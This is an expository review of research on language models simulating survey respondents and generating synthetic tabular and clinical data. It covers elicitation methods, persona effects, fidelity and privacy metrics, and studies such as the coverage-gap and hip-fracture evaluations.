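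A language model can answer each survey question separately, or it can see its earlier answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, compared the two approaches using small models fine-tuned on survey data. On one European survey, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was off by 0.36 when the model answered questions separately and by 0.08 when it answered in sequence. But in 11 of 12 settings, the sequential model, which was trained on whole questionnaires, less accurately reproduced the share of people who chose each answer.

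Earlier answers also help models without fine-tuning, but usually not enough to clearly beat simple statistical methods. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys, with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt. They measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated respondent across all 100 answers. All six models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently, based on the share of people who chose each option. Putting the full answer history in the prompt improved every model on both surveys, but only two of the 12 combinations of model and survey then clearly beat that program. None beat a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. Both the program and the copula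 had the advantage of using the human answers.

Context windows are now long enough to fit a whole questionnaire in one prompt. Lam and colleagues found that this took 3 seconds per respondent and cost half as much as sending one question or block of questions per call, which took 20 seconds. The averages were about as accurate, with a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations for the single prompt and 0.40 for separate calls. Of the 75 preprints they reviewed, 66 had used separate calls and 17 a single prompt, including eight that used both. The separate calls kept blocks together, such as the eight questions on immigration, so the comparison is little evidence about asking every question on its own. Neither method reproduced how opinions were related to one another among real Singaporeans.

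### Recording one answer or a distribution

Researchers can turn a model's reply to a persona prompt into data in several ways. They can make the model choose one option, read the probabilities it assigns to the possible first tokens of its answer, ask it to state a probability for every option, or let it write freely and then classify the text.

These choices matter because a persona stands for many people. If the model assigns each of 100 identical personas a 60% chance of voting Republican, recording the most likely answer produces a 100% Republican vote, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%.

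*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of generating survey answers across 32 million simulated answers, using ten open models and four surveys on politics in the United States and Germany. Making the model choose from a fixed list was the best method overall for predicting individual people's answers. Asking the model to state probabilities was the most reliable method for predicting the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state. For the 2017 German election, this reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 compared with reading first-token probabilities.

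Ahnert and colleagues advise against reading token probabilities at all, although Argyle and colleagues used them for their vote result. One test reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters, which should not affect the answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when choosing from a fixed list. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning explains the difference, because it trains models on tasks that resemble choosing from a list and leaves their token probabilities poorly matched to human answers. GPT-3, which Argyle and colleagues used, had not been tuned this way. Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently help.

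When a model gives probabilities for the possible answers, a program still has to draw from them to produce rows of data. Unless each drawn answer is added to the prompt for the next question, the program draws each answer without regard to the respondent's other answers, which is the same problem as asking the questions separately.

### Asking for a number or a sentence

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compares asking a model for a number on a 1-to-5 scale, the obvious method, with asking it for a sentence. The team, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same product descriptions and answered as personas with the participants'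 demographics.

When the models had to give a number, they mostly answered 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The team then let the models reply in a sentence or two and turned the text into a rating with a method called semantic similarity rating. It uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method compares the reply's list with the lists for five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale.

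Suppose the reply "I'd probably buy it" has similarities of 0.50, 0.51, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.55 to the reference sentences for ratings 1 to 5. Dividing each by their sum would give nearly equal probabilities, between 19% and 22%. The method therefore subtracts the lowest similarity from each, which leaves 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.05, and then divides by the new sum of 0.20. This gives probabilities of 0% for a 1, 5% for a 2, 20% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 25% for a 5. The team averaged the results from six sets of reference sentences.

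| Method | Match to human distribution, GPT-4o | Match to human distribution, Gemini | Share of human ceiling, GPT-4o | Share of human ceiling, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.26 | 0.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Sentence, which the same model then rates | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% | 90% |
| Sentence, with similarity rating | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% | about 90% |

The match is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 means identical. To estimate the human ceiling, the team randomly split each survey's participants in half 2,000 times and correlated the 57 product averages from one half with those from the other. The correlation between simulated and human averages reached about 90% of that ceiling. The paper calls this 90% of human test–retest reliability, but nobody took a survey twice. The figure describes how well the method ranks products, not the share of answers it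 got right.

One measure can also improve while the other gets worse. When the team removed the demographics from Gemini's prompt, the match to the human distribution rose to 0.91, but the share of the ceiling fell to 50%, meaning the simulated ratings were much less informative about which products people preferred.

The 90% may be optimistic for other surveys, because the team wrote and adjusted the reference sentences using these same 57 surveys. The team also warns that people discuss oral care at length online, which is unlikely to be true of every product. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the method in eight subject areas and found that the share of exactly matching ratings varied from 33% to 90%, though on only 69 cases. Reference sentences about everyday behavior did 29 percentage points better than those in formal survey language.

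### Short profiles and long histories

Demographic personas are easy to build because the data has already been collected, but they provide little information about a particular person. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding by Venkit and colleagues that demographics explain roughly 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond.

Models nevertheless answer as if the persona settled the question. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built one persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The persona details explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, and the variation that came from the persona was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large in the simulated answers. Real people with the same profile often disagree, while the model gives all their personas something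 close to the typical answer. Running the same persona again did not restore this disagreement, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

These personas already included personal values, and the models relied on them far more than on other details. When the team removed the three most influential facts, the models relied on a few of the remaining ones instead. Suchecki and Florès conclude that adding detail to a persona may make the answers more predictable without making them more like the individual's own.

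Small changes in how the prompt presents the same facts also affect the answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, predicted 340 Americans' views on vaccines from six facts about each person. In one version, they moved party identification from last place to first and replaced a casual description with a formal survey record. On a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, these two changes together raised agreement with the real answers by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The Gemini gain could be chance. The formal prompts, averaged over the positions of party identification, also moved Claude's overall distribution of answers further from the human one. A researcher who chooses a prompt by how well it predicts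 individuals may therefore get worse population figures.

A digital twin uses a much longer description, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of earlier answers from one person. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) built each simulated respondent from 258 answers that a real person had given a year before. Its review of earlier work found that interviews, survey histories and example answers all improve simulations, but in one set of 19 studies the correlation between twins and the people they were based on averaged only about 0.2. Building twins also requires collecting data from real people first, so twins can only replace later surveys.

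### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Organizations that repeat their surveys can train a model on the old results. Tigre and Souto describe a study by Brand and colleagues on what people would pay for laptop features. GPT-3.5 overestimated the value of a built-in projector about threefold, and fine-tuning greatly reduced the error. The newer GPT-4o came close to the human estimates.

A fine-tuned model may still get the correlations between answers wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Huang and colleagues train one model on single questions to learn how often people choose each option, and a separate model on complete questionnaires to learn which answers go together. The second model then generates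 many candidate questionnaires, and a program reweights them so that the share choosing each option matches the first model's estimate.

Suppose 70% of the candidates report high satisfaction but the first model estimates 50%. The program gives each highly satisfied candidate a weight of 50/70 = 0.71 and each of the others 50/30 = 1.67. It repeats this for every question until all the shares match the first model's estimates, then draws whole questionnaires according to the weights. Because it never changes the answers within a questionnaire, it largely preserves the links between them.

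On the European survey, this method matched the separate-question model on individual shares and reduced the error in Cronbach's alpha from 0.36 to 0.08, or from 0.41 to 0.07 with only 1,000 people to train on. Huang and colleagues also used the method to choose a price and stock level from a small consumer survey. It earned the highest simulated profit, but its lead over the sequential model could have been due to chance because the test group had only 97 people.

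## Which tests show whether generated data match human data?

Huang and colleagues judged their simulated respondents on how many chose each option and whether related answers agreed, and the model that did better on one test usually did worse on the other. Results often differ between tests because some compare more of the table at once than others. The easiest tests compare one column at a time. Harder ones compare pairs of columns, regression results, whole rows, and the predictions a researcher can make from the data. Another kind checks whether generated rows are too close to real people's records.

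To see how far apart the results can be, take 1,000 real adults and 1,000 generated ones, and record only whether each has a degree and a high income:

| Group | Real data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and high income | 40% | 25% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% |
| Degree only | 10% | 25% |
| High income only | 10% | 25% |

In both tables, half the adults have a degree and half have a high income. The correlation between the two columns is (0.40 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6 in the real data and 0 in the generated data.

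Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, ran most of these tests on tables from current models. They sampled 1,000 records of hip fracture patients from Japanese hospitals and gave three models the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine numerical columns, and the percentages for three categorical ones. The prompt asked for clinically plausible links between columns but gave no correlations. Each model wrote one table of 1,000 patients, with these results:

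| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in column means (standardized) | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average Wasserstein distance (standardized) | 0.253 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
| Average error in 36 correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |
| Variation explained in real patients' recovery (0.262 with real training data) | 0.167 | −0.080 | 0.146 |

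GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst column means, and its table was nevertheless the most useful for predicting real patients' recovery.

### Single columns

The total variation distance (TVD) suits columns of categories. For a scale such as life satisfaction, the Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced answers have moved. On a whole-number scale it is

W = the sum, over every point k on the scale, of |F(k) − G(k)|,

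where F(k) is the share of real answers at or below k, and G(k) is the same share in the generated data. Suppose 20% of real adults answer 7 and the generated column turns all of these into 8s. The shares differ only at k = 7, by 0.20, so W is 0.2 points. If the 7s became 0s instead, the shares would differ by 0.20 at each of the seven points from 0 to 6, and W would be 1.4 points. TVD is 0.20 in both cases. So is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest single gap between F and G, which Zhang and colleagues list among the usual fidelity measures for tables. Researchers often divide W by the real column's standard deviation, so that they can average over columns with different units.

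A cruder measure is the standardized mean difference, the gap between the two means divided by the typical standard deviation. It can be zero even when a generated column is visibly wrong. The hip fracture study included the Barthel Index at admission, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a patient manages everyday activities. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the real mean of 15.9 and standard deviation of 26.6, so the standardized mean difference was 0.000. But the median score was 5 in the real data and 0 in Gemini's, and the 75th percentile was 15 in the real data and about 26 in Gemini's. The standardized Wasserstein distance was 0.234, the largest for any of Gemini's columns.

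The prompt included that mean and standard deviation, so matching them mostly shows that the model followed instructions. A model can still fail to match them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it received the same figures and generated patients with an average of 4.9.

None of these measures can detect a missing relationship between columns. For the table of degrees and incomes, all of them are exactly 0 on both columns.

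### Pairs of columns

An association matrix shows how strongly each pair of columns is related. Researchers compute one matrix from the real data and one from the generated data, then compare them entry by entry. They use an ordinary (Pearson) or rank (Spearman) correlation for numbers, and other coefficients for categories. The degree and income table has only one pair, and its error is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The hip fracture study has 36 correlations because its nine numerical columns form 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs.

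Two random samples of 1,000 real patients would differ by about 0.04 on a weak correlation, so the models' average errors of 0.09 to 0.11 are well beyond chance. An average can also hide a large error in a single pair. Among real patients, length of stay and amount of rehabilitation had a correlation of 0.73. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's table the correlation was 0.02, which would mislead anyone using the table to study length of stay. Between 12 and 15 of the 36 correlations had the wrong sign, but this is less worrying because many of them were close to zero in the real data.

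Generated columns can also be linked too strongly. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, on 52 attitude questions. One of its measures was the share of all variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension explains. For two columns with a positive correlation, this share is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, or 80% for the real adults in the example and 50% for the generated ones. In the 28 models, by contrast, the personas' opinions were linked much more strongly than those of real Americans. An average of absolute errors does not distinguish links that are too weak from links that are too strong, so it helps to report the signed differences as well.

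The result also depends on whether the researcher correlates individual answers or group averages. Williams and colleagues proposed a score that averages the answers within each demographic group and then correlates the averages. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a group leaves this score unchanged, even though it destroys the links between each person's answers. On the World Values Survey, a program that drew every answer independently within each group scored 0.994, where 1 is perfect, nearly the same as the 0.995 that two random halves of the human sample scored against each other.

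Even a correct matrix of correlations across people describes only pairs of columns. For example, a dataset could have three yes/no columns, where the first two are independent and evenly split between "yes" and "no", and the third is "yes" exactly when the first two agree. Every pair of columns then has a correlation of 0. A generator that filled each cell by a coin toss would reproduce this matrix, but half of its rows would break the rule for the third column.

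### Regression coefficients

Researchers often want to estimate a regression coefficient, such as the difference in income between people with and without a degree after adjusting for age. Comparing the coefficients from the real and generated data therefore tests whether the generated data reproduce the study's finding. In the real table above, 80% of graduates and 20% of other adults have a high income, so the coefficient on a degree is 0.6. In the generated table both shares are 50%, so the coefficient is 0 and a researcher would conclude that education and income are unrelated.

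Momosaki and colleagues used 11 columns to predict the Barthel Index at discharge. They reported standardized coefficients, which give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient for the total amount of rehabilitation was 0.007 in the real data and 0.487 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's table. The generated table would suggest that, other things equal, patients who receive more rehabilitation leave hospital in much better condition, but the real records show almost no such association. The team added this analysis after planning the study and describes it as exploratory.

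A coefficient can also be right because two errors cancel. Suppose life satisfaction in the human data has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with income. An income one standard deviation higher then goes with 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points more satisfaction. Generated answers with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 would also give 0.6 points. Generated answers often vary too little and correlate too strongly, so researchers should compare standard deviations and correlations as well as coefficients.

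### Life histories and SSDataBench

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, combined tests like these in a benchmark called SSDataBench, published in May 2026. Its starting point is the purpose of a representative survey, which is to estimate facts about a population. Generated data should therefore reproduce population-level patterns, whether or not any single row is a good guess about a particular person. The team tested 15 models on five kinds of pattern:

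1. the distribution of single variables
2. associations between two variables
3. predictions of an outcome from several variables
4. the distribution of life event sequences
5. associations between those sequences and people's other characteristics.

The last two need data collected from the same people over years. Four of the seven surveys provide this: the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and Add Health in the United States, the China Family Panel Studies, and Understanding Society in the United Kingdom. The other three are snapshots of the US population: the Census, the Current Population Survey and the General Social Survey. Together, the surveys cover demographics, socioeconomic status, marriage, health, abilities and attitudes.

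Xie and colleagues found that the models strongly tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. Tests that check one column at a time can easily miss this. Suppose 60% of real people finish school, find a job, marry and have a child, in that order, and the other 40% follow a dozen other sequences. A model that gives 95% of its people the common sequence could still get the average age at marriage right, but its table would be useless for studying people who have children before they marry.

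The finding applies to prompts that give the model only a few facts about each person. The team reports preliminary evidence that training a model on data from the field makes its output considerably more realistic.

### Whole rows

Instead of choosing which patterns to check, a researcher can train a classifier to find any difference between real and generated rows. The researcher mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and measures how often it is right on the rest. The best accuracy any classifier could reach is

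½ × (1 + TVD between the two joint distributions).

In the degree and income table, the TVD over the four combinations is 0.30, so a classifier can be right at most 65% of the time. It reaches that limit by calling a row real if the person has both a degree and a high income or has neither, which is right for 80% of the real rows and 50% of the generated ones. The formula also gives a minimum TVD from a classifier's accuracy. The classifier that Borisov and colleagues ran on GReaT's version of the Adult table was right 70% of the time, so the TVD between the two joint distributions was about 0.40 or more.

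An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was weak. A plain logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each column, and in this example no column is informative alone, so it would score 50% and the generated table would pass. High accuracy can come from differences that make generated rows easy to spot but do little harm to an analysis, such as GReaT's slightly altered category names, so it helps to check which columns the classifier relied on. The test also cannot detect copying, because a copied row looks the same as a real one.

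The single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the generated rows are unlike any real person or are realistic but may leave out some kinds of people. Zhang and colleagues list separate measures for these two faults. Precision measures whether generated rows fall where real rows are, and recall measures whether they cover the full range of real rows.

### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap, from October 2026, is a measure of this second kind for long questionnaires. Six models did worse on it than independent draws from the human answer shares.

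The measure needs a distance between two people. Kumagae and Kaneko used the Gower distance, which is the average gap over all questions that both answered. For ordered answers, the gap is the difference divided by the length of the scale. For unordered answers, it is 0 if the two people agree and 1 if they do not. For example, one adult aged 35–64 might have vocational training, a middle-band income and a satisfaction of 7, while another in the same age group has a degree, an upper-band income and a satisfaction of 9. The gaps are 0 for age, ½ for education, ½ for income and 2/10 for satisfaction, so the distance is 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.30.

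The program then finds the nearest generated respondent for every real one and takes the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the least covered people fare without letting one outlier decide the result. It divides this by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

coverage gap = 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest generated person ÷ 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person.

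A value of 1 means the generated respondents are as close to the real ones as a second human sample would be. Kumagae and Kaneko checked this by replacing the generated respondents with a separate sample of real people, and got 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

The study used 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the 2017 World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 American National Election Studies, or ANES (5,453 people). It sorted the respondents into several hundred overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, each defined by up to eight characteristics. For each group, every model answered as 100 simulated respondents, and the study compared their answers with those from random draws of 100 real people in the same group. Each model gave 13.3 million answers in total.

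Kumagae and Kaneko fitted three baselines to the real answers in each group: the independent draws, the Gaussian copula, and a latent class model, which assumes the group contains two types of people, each with its own answer frequencies. The table gives the coverage gap and the same ratio in the reverse direction, from each generated respondent to the nearest real one.

| Generator | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, ANES | Reverse ratio, World Values Survey | Reverse ratio, ANES |
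|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | 1.143 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
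| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | 0.946 | 0.976 |

Xie and colleagues found that models reduce people to a few types. Here a program with only two types per group covered the real respondents better than any of the six models.

The reverse ratio distinguishes two kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 had reverse ratios below 1 on both surveys, so their respondents stayed close to typical people and did not cover unusual ones. On ANES, the other three models had ratios well above 1, so some of their respondents gave combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the sample. The first group's results depend on the use of the 95th percentile. At the median, models that cluster around typical people beat the independent draws in five of the 12 combinations of model and survey, because their simulated respondents cover the middle of the population fairly well.

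The baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same real people they used for scoring. To measure how much this helped, they fitted the baselines to 100 people and scored on another 100 in each group with at least 200 people. The copula's gap on the World Values Survey rose from 1.047 to 1.088, and the gap for independent draws rose from 1.156 to 1.165. Every LLM still had a larger gap than every baseline, except that Llama 3.3 tied with the independent draws on ANES (1.273 and 1.272).

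However, the baselines were built from the answers of 100 real people per group. A researcher without survey data could not build them, so the result does not show that a copula could replace a language model.

Part of the gap arises because the models choose options in the wrong proportions. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers so that the share choosing each option matched the real share in the group, the gaps fell to between 1.126 and 1.150 on the World Values Survey and between 1.178 and 1.232 on ANES. These gaps are smaller than those for the independent draws and larger than those for the copula. Since the adjusted answers and the independent draws have the same percentages, the models must reproduce some of the real relationships between answers.

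Other changes helped less. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the gap by at most 0.033. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are larger and more expensive, had slightly smaller gaps than the independent draws on ANES (1.262 and 1.250, against 1.266) but larger ones on the World Values Survey (1.199 and 1.238, against 1.161). Simulating more respondents narrows the gap for any method, but three open models were still between 1.09 and 1.17 with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones. On the World Values Survey, they would need at least 500,000 per group to reach 1 if the trend held. No setting gave a model a smaller gap than the copula's.

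The study covered only US residents, used no fine-tuned models, and did not include GPT-6 or its contemporaries. A gap of 1.27 on the study's measure cannot be converted into an error in any particular estimate. The measure is also meaningless for tables with few columns, because with two yes/no columns practically every real person has an exact match. A generator that copied the real respondents would get a perfect 0.

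### Training on generated data and testing on real data

If the generated data will be used to train a predictive model, the obvious test is to train one on them, measure its accuracy on real people, and compare it with a model trained on other real data. In the degree and income example, a model trained on the real table predicts a high income for graduates and a low one for everyone else, and it is right 80% of the time. In the generated table, degree and income are unrelated, so a model trained on it is right 50% of the time.

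For the hip fracture patients, a regression trained on real records explained 26% of the variation in the Barthel Index at discharge among patients outside its training data. Regressions trained on the tables generated by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini explained 17% and 15%. The one trained on Claude's table scored −8%, meaning its predictions were worse than giving every real patient the same average score. Yet the same kind of regression explained 63% of the variation within Claude's own table, so a researcher who tested it only on generated rows would have wrongly concluded that it predicted well. These results are not enough to rank the models, because the study produced only one table per model and the prompt had included summary statistics for the test patients.

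The test covers only the column that the researcher chooses to predict. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) illustrates the problem with a table describing a ball under gravity, whose columns include its density, volume, mass, distance from another ball and the forces on it. SMOTE, a method that blends records, beat other generators on the usual measures, including this test. But it preserved only the relations around the predicted force and broke most of the physical laws that connect the other columns.

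Jiang and colleagues propose "global utility", which makes every column the prediction target in turn and measures how well the remaining columns predict it. The table of 1,000 adults would need four such tests, one each for age, education, income and satisfaction. The team tested 13 generators on 29 datasets and concluded that developers should not rely on distribution and single-target tests alone. Where experts already know the causal structure, researchers can check the generated data against it more directly. If age affects income only through education, for example, then age and income should be unrelated among people with the same education. The researcher lists all such statements and counts how many hold in the generated data. Few real datasets have an agreed causal structure, but global utility does not need one.

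### Closeness to real records

In all the tests so far, more similar data score better, but a table made to protect people's privacy can be too similar to the real data. The usual check is the distance to the closest record, which is the distance from a generated row to the nearest real row. Pelusi and colleagues divided the average of this distance by the average distance from a real row to its nearest real neighbor. Kumagae and Kaneko describe a version that uses medians instead. In both versions, a ratio below 1 is a warning sign.

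However, a low ratio does not prove copying. The reverse ratio in the coverage gap study is the same as this privacy measure when it uses medians. On the World Values Survey it was 0.87 for Llama 3.3, 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.94 for Gemma 4, although the prompts contained no real respondent's answers. These models gave typical answers, which are close to many people's answers. A better test sets aside some real records that the generator never receives. If the generated rows are clearly closer to the records the generator did receive than to those set aside, it has probably copied some of them.

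The median distance also hides rare cases. If 20 of 1,000 generated rows are exact copies of patients' records, the median barely changes, but those 20 patients have lost their privacy, so researchers should also check the smallest distances. In a table with few columns, the distances can't show whether anyone's privacy was lost. Every row of the generated degree and income table exactly matches at least 100 real people, yet the table exposes none of them.

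Distance measures the actual risk only indirectly, so Zhang and colleagues also list simulated attacks. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, someone who knows part of a record tries to guess the rest, such as a diagnosis.

### What a fair test needs

The tests need human data for comparison, so they cover only questions that people have already answered. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on these tests does not provide the formal guarantees that confirmatory research usually requires. Statistical correction with a human sample is meant to provide them. Even for the tested questions, a score means little without a human ceiling (how closely human data agree with each other), a simple baseline,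 and outcomes that could not have been in the model's training data.

The human ceiling is the error to expect between people, and researchers can estimate it by comparing random halves of the human sample, as Maier and colleagues did. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compares this figure with the errors of four models that answered as different kinds of patients. On eight questions about perceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.75 for both highly educated patients and men. The two halves of the human sample differed by 0.65 among the highly educated and by 0.27 among men, so the model came close to the ceiling for the first group but had nearly three times the human error for the second. A model can have a slightly lower error than the ceiling because each half contains fewer people and is noisier than the full sample. GPT-5.2 had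 an error of 0.50 for women, against 0.59 between the human halves.

The right ceiling for a digital twin's accuracy is how often the real person repeats their own earlier answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a twin that is right 68% of the time has reached 85% of the ceiling.

Comparing the generator with a simple baseline shows whether the model contributed anything. In the degree and income example, tossing two coins per person would produce the same table as the generator. For voting, the baseline could assign all partisans to their own party's candidate, which would already account for much of the agreement that Argyle and colleagues found. Momosaki and colleagues had no baseline with unlinked columns, and say their study therefore cannot show an advantage over conventional methods. Fitting the baseline to the people used for scoring gives it too much information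 and makes it too strong, as in the main coverage gap results, so it should be fitted to a separate group.

The third requirement guards against leakage, in which the model has met the test answers, or reports of them, in its training text. Leakage can only make a model look better, so failures on public data still count. The World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES were both public when the six models took the coverage test, and the models failed anyway. A good score on the same surveys would have been much harder to interpret. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends private test data for this reason. Future events also work, such as the 14 Senate races in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

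Organizations that hold unpublished surveys can offer the same protection on a larger scale. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026), a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, opened in August 2026. Entrants simulate people in hard-to-reach populations, and the organizers score the simulations against unreleased survey records from the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Bank, covering about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries.

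## Can generated records replace real ones in medicine and machine learning?

Privacy law, ethics review and hospital rules prevent many researchers from using patient records. Teams that build predictive models often have access to records, but from too few patients. Generated records could help both groups.

### Surgical patients from a description

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for a table of 6,166 surgical patients with 13 columns, including age, height, weight, operation type and length of stay. They compared it with VitalDB, a public set of records from Seoul National University Hospital, cut to the same 13 columns and 6,166 adults. The first prompt described the columns only in words. The second also included the mean, standard deviation and range of VitalDB's numerical columns and the percentages for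 its categories.

| Column | Real patients | Prompt with descriptions | Prompt with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 61.8 kg | 97.4 kg | 61.7 kg |
| Average length of operation | 2.3 hours | 6.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Patients with diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| Patients who needed a transfusion | 5.3% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Patients in ASA class 4 or 5 | 0.6% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| Average body mass index | 23.3 | 32.6 | 23.6 |

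The ASA class is an anesthesiologist's rating of how ill a patient is before surgery. Class 4 means the illness is a constant threat to life, and class 5 means the patient is not expected to survive without the operation. In the table made from descriptions, 40% of patients were in class 4 or 5.

That table had no missing values, every category was one the prompt allowed, and every body mass index (BMI) was correct for the patient's height and weight. But 11 of the 13 columns differed significantly from the real ones. The two exceptions were sex, which is close to an even split in both, and the case number, which counts the rows.

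The errors seem to arise because GPT-4o chose a plausible range for each column and drew evenly from it. The generated heights run from 150 to 199 cm and average 174.5, the exact midpoint. Ages run from 18 to 89 and average 53.5, again the midpoint, and the yes/no columns are close to 50/50. The data are realistic, as Barr and colleagues call them, only in the sense that no single value is impossible.

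When the prompt included the statistics, 12 of the 13 columns showed no significant difference from the real data. But GPT-4o had been given the figures it was meant to match, and those 12 columns again include the case number. The tests also compared only averages and percentages.

BMI was the only column that failed, and the only one that depends on the relation between two others. GPT-4o matched the average height and weight, but its average BMI was too high. The published confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of BMI was about 3.6 among the real patients and 5.2 in the generated table. Drawing height and weight independently would give an average BMI of about 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5, very close to GPT-4o's results. Among real people, taller ones tend to weigh more, which keeps BMI in a narrower range. The generated table probably contains too many tall,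 light patients and short, heavy ones.

Barr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test relations between columns. They also did not train a predictive model on the table or try another language model. Momosaki and colleagues did test relations between columns in their hip fracture study, using newer models and a similar prompt, and found large errors in some of those relations.

### Records that match nobody

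In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) defined a hallucination as a generated record with no exact match in the population from which the training data came, after sorting numerical values into bins. This definition includes impossible patients, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and possible patients who are absent from that population, such as a man with breast cancer if the population includes none.

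The study used 12 health datasets, each covering between 31,000 and 4 million people, and treated each as a complete population. Varying which columns to include gave 6,354 versions. For each version, seven generators trained on 10,000 records and then produced ten tables.

The hallucination rate ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%, and it rose with the number of columns and possible values. The definition makes high rates almost inevitable. Ten columns with ten possible values each allow 10 billion combinations, far more than the 4 million people in the largest dataset, so most believable new rows will match nobody. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how many records were medically absurd.

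Pilgram and colleagues then tested whether hallucinations make generated data worse for training prognostic models, which predict a patient's outcome. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For most generators, they found no effect. The largest effect was a loss of 0.0002 for each percentage point of hallucinations, or 0.02 between a table with none and one made up entirely of them. This is probably because many mismatches involve very rare categories or columns that have little to do with the outcome.

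This estimate is based on about a fifth of the trained generators, because the analysis required datasets whose hallucination rates varied widely, and most rates were close to 100%.

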